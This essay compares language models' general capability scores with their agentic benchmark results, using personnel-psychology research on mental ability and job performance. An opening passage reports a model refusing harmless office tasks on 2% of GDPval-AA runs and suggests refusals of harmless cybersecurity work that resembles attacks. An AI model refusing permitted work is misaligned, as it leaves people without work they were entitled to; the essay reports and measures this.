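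When Claude Fable 5 declines a request, Claude Opus 4.8 can take over. Artificial Analysis found that this happened on 2% of GDPval-AA tasks. Even if every switch had turned a certain win into a certain loss, Fable 5's score would have dropped by less than 20 Elo points, and it led Opus 4.8 by 180. Refusals are therefore too rare to matter much in office work. They could matter more in cybersecurity, where harmless tasks may resemble attacks.

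In the failed attempts that Shi and colleagues studied, GPT-5.4 tended either to solve a hard problem quickly or to give up, and it gave up more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex. Gemini often replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one it found on the web, especially on tests of knowledge. This could plausibly make a model stronger on exams than as an agent, because web results can't mislead a model that takes an exam without tools. The behaviour is well documented, but how many points each model loses because of it is unknown.

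**Faulty or exploitable scoring.** Human reviewers working for Shi and colleagues found that about a third of the hardest tasks they checked were broken. One test of software repair required exact log messages that the instructions never mentioned, so a model that happened to write in the expected format would score higher than an equally good model that didn't. Shi and colleagues also cite audits of SWE-bench in which many apparent successes came from leaked solutions, memorisation or weak tests, and stricter tests changed the order of the models. These audits show that scoring faults can make a model's agentic results depart from its general score, but they do not show that any pair in the table differs for this reason.

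### The size of the departures

Since September 2024, the ECI of the best models has risen by about 14 points a year, so departures can be expressed as months of progress. Qwen3.7 Max scored 4.9% in Terminus-2, which the fitted curve predicts for a model with an ECI of about 148. Its shortfall is therefore nearly 6 points, or five months. Grok 4.5 matched GPT-5.5 on the Coding Agent Index with an ECI 4.8 points lower, or about four months. The largest departure is on GDPval-AA, where GLM-5 outscored Gemini 3.1 Pro with an ECI 8.4 points lower, or about seven months.

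When Epoch AI launched the ECI, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the February 2026 forecasts for GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 were each off by the equivalent of about 2 points, much less than the departures above.

Comparisons on individual benchmarks give similar proportions. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 was 9.1 points, about half of the 19.2 points that OpenAI gained from Sol to GPT-6 Astra. On GDPval-AA v2, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 differed by 107 Elo points, while Anthropic gained 180 from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.

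Between September 2024 and June 2026, the highest ECI score rose by 26 points, three times the largest of these departures. But in late July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were within 1.5 points of one another, so a departure of 5 points would be enough to change their order.

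## What human intelligence and job performance suggest by comparison

People's scores on different mental tests also correlate, and psychologists have studied for about a century whether the general factor behind them, general mental ability, predicts job performance. *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on hiring and put the correlation between ability and job performance at 0.51. More recent estimates are as low as 0.22. Much of the disagreement comes from how widely the people in a sample differ and how to measure performance, two problems that also affect studies of language models.

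### What a validity of 0.51 predicts

A validity coefficient is the correlation between people's scores on a selection method and their job performance. The 0.51 comes from an aptitude test that the US Employment Service gave to workers over several decades. Hunter and Hunter published an analysis of the results in 1984. According to Schmidt and Hunter, the data covered more than 32,000 employees in 515 jobs, and validity rose with job complexity.

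| Type of job | Validity of general mental ability |
|---|---|
| Professional and managerial | 0.58 |
| Complex technical | 0.56 |
| Medium complexity | 0.51 |
| Semi-skilled | 0.40 |
| Unskilled | 0.23 |

The 0.51 applies only to jobs of medium complexity, such as skilled manual and clerical work, which make up 62% of jobs in the US economy. *Meta-Analysis of the Validity of General Mental Ability for Five Performance Criteria* (Salgado and Moscoso, 2019) gives Hunter and Hunter's overall average as 0.45.

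Even with a validity of 0.51, an intelligence test predicts an individual's job performance poorly. The table shows what three estimates from this literature imply if ability and performance are roughly normally distributed.

| Validity | Variance in performance explained | Chance that someone at the 84th percentile of ability performs below average | Chance that the abler of two people performs better |
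|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 26% | 28% | 67% |
| 0.31 | 10% | 37% | 60% |
| 0.22 | 5% | 41% | 57% |

A weak prediction about one person can still be valuable to an employer who hires many people. Schmidt and Hunter report that the output of skilled workers has a standard deviation of 32% of the average. An employer who hires the top 30% of applicants on an ability test would gain about 19% in output per worker over random hiring if the test's validity is 0.51, and about 11% if it is 0.31. Prediction errors can average out over many hires, but not when someone chooses a single language model for agentic work.

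### Why the estimate fell

The correlation that researchers actually observed in medium-complexity jobs was 0.28. Two corrections raised it to 0.51.

The first correction allows for errors in supervisors' ratings. Two supervisors who rate the same employee agree only moderately, and Hunter assumed a reliability of 0.60. Dividing 0.28 by √0.60 gives 0.36, an estimate of the correlation with a perfectly reliable rating. The second allows for range restriction. Hunter estimated that ability scores spread only 67% as widely among the employees in a typical study as in the whole workforce, and correcting for this raised the estimate by 42%, to 0.51.

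Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, accept the range restriction formula but argue that Hunter and others put the wrong numbers into it. Most studies of hiring methods test people who already have the job, and employers had usually hired them by some other method. Suppose an employer hires the top half of its applicants. If it ranks them by the ability test, the spread of ability among those hired is 60% of the spread among applicants. If it ranks them by an interview that correlates at 0.5 with ability, the spread is still 92%, so little correction is needed.

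The spread would shrink as much as Hunter estimated only if the original hiring method correlated at 0.80 or more with the ability test. Sackett and colleagues found no correlation above about 0.50 between ability and other common hiring methods. They had no trustworthy estimate of the restriction, so they did not correct for it, and their new estimate of the correlation between ability and job performance is 0.31.

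Dropping that correction lowers the estimate from 0.51 back to 0.36, which explains 0.15 of the 0.20 difference. The remaining 0.05 comes from using different data. Sackett and colleagues included jobs at every level of complexity, a later set of Employment Service studies with lower correlations, and two European analyses.

*A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only studies from this century, with 153 samples and 40,740 people. The observed correlation between cognitive ability and job performance was 0.16. Correcting for unreliable ratings, and for range restriction in the studies that tested people before hiring, raised it to 0.22. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, cite 0.23 from an earlier version of this work. They mention two possible reasons for the decline: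 there are fewer manufacturing jobs, and employers now count teamwork and helpfulness as part of good performance.

### Replies in defence of the larger figure

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, defend Hunter's correction by arguing that unemployment offices used the test to refer people to many kinds of work, so the relevant applicants were the whole workforce. They concede that the validity may be lower when an employer chooses among applicants for one job and judges performance by supervisors' ratings.

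The two sides are partly estimating different things. Ability should predict performance better across the whole workforce than among applicants for one job, who probably vary less in ability. Likewise, general capability can predict agentic performance well among all models released since 2019 but poorly among this year's best.

Cucina and Hayes also point out that jobs have become more complex, which should have raised the validity of ability if validity still increases with job complexity, as Hunter and Hunter found. In an older analysis of clerical jobs, correlations were about the same whether people were tested before hiring (0.23) or afterwards (0.21). Cucina and Hayes infer that range restriction is similar in both kinds of study, but this doesn't show that the restriction is large in either.

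Bobko, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *The need for "Considered Estimation" versus "Conservative Estimation"*, object that leaving out corrections makes comparisons between hiring methods misleading. One method may look better than another only because its studies had less range restriction. Sackett's group replies to three of the same critics in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, saying it favours correction wherever the necessary data exist but considers severe restriction uncommon. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025) have since continued the dispute with a defence of ability tests in hiring and admissions.

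A moderate correction may be closer to the truth than a large one or none. Salgado and Moscoso cite a later analysis of the Employment Service data that compared people within three ethnic groups and found a spread 88% as wide as in the unrestricted group. Correcting for that narrower spread raises the validity for medium-complexity jobs from 0.36 to about 0.40.

### Ratings and hands-on tests

How performance is measured may matter as much as the correction for range restriction. Cucina and Hayes reanalysed data that Hunter had collected separately from the Employment Service studies. Ability correlated at 0.27 with supervisors' ratings and at 0.49 with hands-on tests, in which people carry out tasks from the job. Both figures are corrected for unreliable measures of performance but not for range restriction, so the dispute over that correction doesn't affect them.

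US Army research found an even larger gap. Ability had a validity of 0.65 for predicting general soldiering proficiency and 0.15 for predicting a factor based on ratings by supervisors and peers. However, the proficiency measure included written tests of job knowledge, which resemble ability tests and would raise the correlation.

Sackett and colleagues (2023) explain the gap by distinguishing typical from maximum performance. A soldier who repairs a radio while an observer marks each step on a checklist will probably try hard. A supervisor's rating covers months of ordinary work, in which effort varies more. Cucina and Hayes doubt that hands-on tests measure only maximum performance, because personality also predicts results on them.

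An agentic benchmark is much more like the radio test than a supervisor's rating, because the model gets a defined task and a program usually checks the result. If the comparison with people is useful at all, the relevant human figure is therefore about 0.5 rather than 0.2 or 0.3. The lower figures may better indicate how an agent's colleagues would judge it over months of varied work, which few benchmarks measure.

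### How ability works through job knowledge

Psychologists have also asked why abler people tend to do better work. *Impact of Job Experience and Ability on Job Knowledge, Work Sample Performance* (Schmidt, Hunter and Outerbridge, 1986) combined four studies with 1,474 people in total. It used path analysis, in which researchers draw assumed causes as arrows between variables and estimate the strength of each arrow from the correlations. To estimate an indirect effect, they multiply the strengths of the arrows along its route.

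For example, suppose ability affects job knowledge with a strength of 0.5 and job knowledge affects performance with a strength of 0.6. The indirect effect of ability on performance is then 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.30. If ability also has a direct effect on performance of 0.06, the total effect is 0.36, and five-sixths of it passes through job knowledge.

These invented numbers match the proportion that Schmidt and Hunter report for jobs without supervisory duties, where the direct effect is about 20% as large as the indirect one. In supervisory jobs, it is about 50% as large. More able people do better work mostly because they learn more about the job and learn it faster. Job knowledge was also the strongest influence on how well people did on work samples in the 1986 study.

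Experience works in much the same way, by giving people time to learn. Among people with up to five years in a job, experience correlates at 0.33 with supervisors' ratings and 0.47 with results on work samples. After about five years, more experience adds little, but ability still predicts performance.

*The Role of Early Supervisory Experience in Supervisor Performance* tested a similar path model on 570 soldiers. The path model fit best when it included an effect of ability on experience, probably because the army gave more able soldiers more chances to supervise. Developers may likewise give the most agentic training to their strongest language models. If so, general capability would predict agentic success partly because more capable models receive more of that training.

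In this account, job knowledge links general intelligence to job performance, much as coding skill is hypothesized to link general capability to agentic success in language models. Correlations alone cannot establish the direction of causation in either case, but the question is easier to settle for models because researchers can run training experiments.

People and language models also differ in when they learn. People take an ability test and then spend years learning the job, so the test predicts how much they will learn. A language model's parameters usually stay fixed while it works. It can use what it reads during a task, but it gained most of its job knowledge in training, before anyone measured its exam or agentic scores. Exam scores show what a model has learned and may be a poor guide to how fast it would learn something new.

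The closest human parallel to agentic training is job training, where cognitive ability predicts performance with a validity of 0.56. By analogy, models with higher general capability should gain more from the same amount of agentic training, but nobody has tested this yet.

### What else predicts job performance

Ability is only one of many predictors, and Sackett and colleagues have lowered the estimates for most of them.

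| Selection method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Conscientiousness test | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The methods with the highest validity now tend to be designed for a particular job, such as a work sample test that asks an applicant to repair faulty electric motors. An agentic benchmark is a work sample, so the human results suggest choosing an agent by its success at similar work rather than by its exam scores. However, work samples rank only slightly above ability tests in the new estimates, and their advantage presumably depends on how closely the sample resembles the job.

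Sackett and colleagues also combined six methods, including ability tests, structured interviews and conscientiousness tests. Leaving out the ability tests lowered the combined validity from 0.66 to 0.46 with the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 with the new ones. Some of the other methods also partly measure ability, so the smaller drop doesn't mean that ability hardly matters.

Conscientiousness improves predictions of job performance because it is almost unrelated to ability. When two predictors are uncorrelated, the validity of the best combination is the square root of the sum of their squared validities. The older estimates give √(0.51² + 0.31²), or 0.60, and the newer ones √(0.31² + 0.21²), or 0.37. Conscientious people also acquire more job knowledge than others of the same ability, probably because they work longer and harder.

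Agents have habits that resemble conscientiousness, such as testing their work, keeping to instructions and persisting after a failure. In the study of 80 models' working styles, only a tendency to plan had a clear positive relation to success. Newer models also planned more, so planning may be correlated with general capability, whereas conscientiousness in people is independent of ability.

The evidence from training is more persuasive. After training on office tasks, one model tested its software repairs more often and solved more of the problems. Something like conscientiousness may therefore help agents, but developers can train it, and users can partly control it by allowing more time or computation. An employer can't adjust a new employee's conscientiousness in the same way. The same model could also be more persistent in one harness than in another, which makes it harder to treat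 persistence as a trait of the model.

### How far the comparison holds

Writers on AI have compared language models with people mainly on the general factor itself. Ilić and Gignac, for example, conclude that language models have a general factor much like the human one. Zhu's analysis of "economic" benchmarks is closer to a study of hiring. In that analysis, a model's average on the other benchmarks explained a share of variance equivalent to a correlation of 0.88.

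This is far above any validity coefficient for people, but it does not show that general ability matters more for agents, because language models differ from one another much more than job applicants do. If ability correlated at 0.5 with performance in people, and the sample then varied three times as widely in ability, applying the range restriction formula in reverse would give a correlation of 0.87. Among the strongest models, the correlation implied by Zhu's data is only about 0.5.

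Noise in human ratings explains less of the difference. Ratings with a reliability of 0.60 would reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to 0.39. Automatic scoring avoids disagreements between supervisors, and researchers can run a benchmark many times, which makes its scores more reliable but does not correct a faulty test. Salgado and Moscoso cite similar gains from observing people for longer, with the reliability of workers' output records rising from 0.55 after one week to 0.97 after 30 weeks.

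The human results suggest that general capability should matter more in more complex agentic work. Unreliable ratings don't explain why ability matters more in complex jobs. Supervisors agree less about complex jobs (0.48) than about simple ones (0.60), which would hide some of the advantage of ability in complex work. Testing this idea in models would require simple and complex tasks that are equally far from the ceiling, since saturated tasks show weak correlations regardless of complexity.

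**Training for the test.** People can practise for an ability test, but they don't usually spend most of their education on it. Developers can train models directly for exams or for agentic work, and either kind of training can change one score without changing the other much. The correlation between people's ability test scores and their job performance is therefore a poor guide to how far a developer could separate the two scores in a model.

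The Employment Service data covered tens of thousands of people, and the human studies covered hundreds of jobs and employers. Studies of language models often include between 10 and 100 models, many of them closely related, so a correlation among current models may partly reflect the practices of a few companies.

Early research on hiring shows how small samples can mislead. Studies of the same test in similar jobs gave such different results that, by the 1940s, psychologists believed a test's validity depended on subtle features of each workplace. Most studies had only 40 to 70 employees. In the late 1970s, Schmidt and Hunter showed that most of the differences came from chance and other statistical artefacts.

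Studies of agents have the same problem, but worse. If the true correlation between general capability and an agentic benchmark is 0.7, a study of 14 unrelated models could easily find a correlation anywhere from 0.27 to 0.90. Psychologists dealt with this by pooling studies of different people. Pooling works less well for language models because almost every study includes the same few frontier models, so the same peculiarities affect almost all the results.
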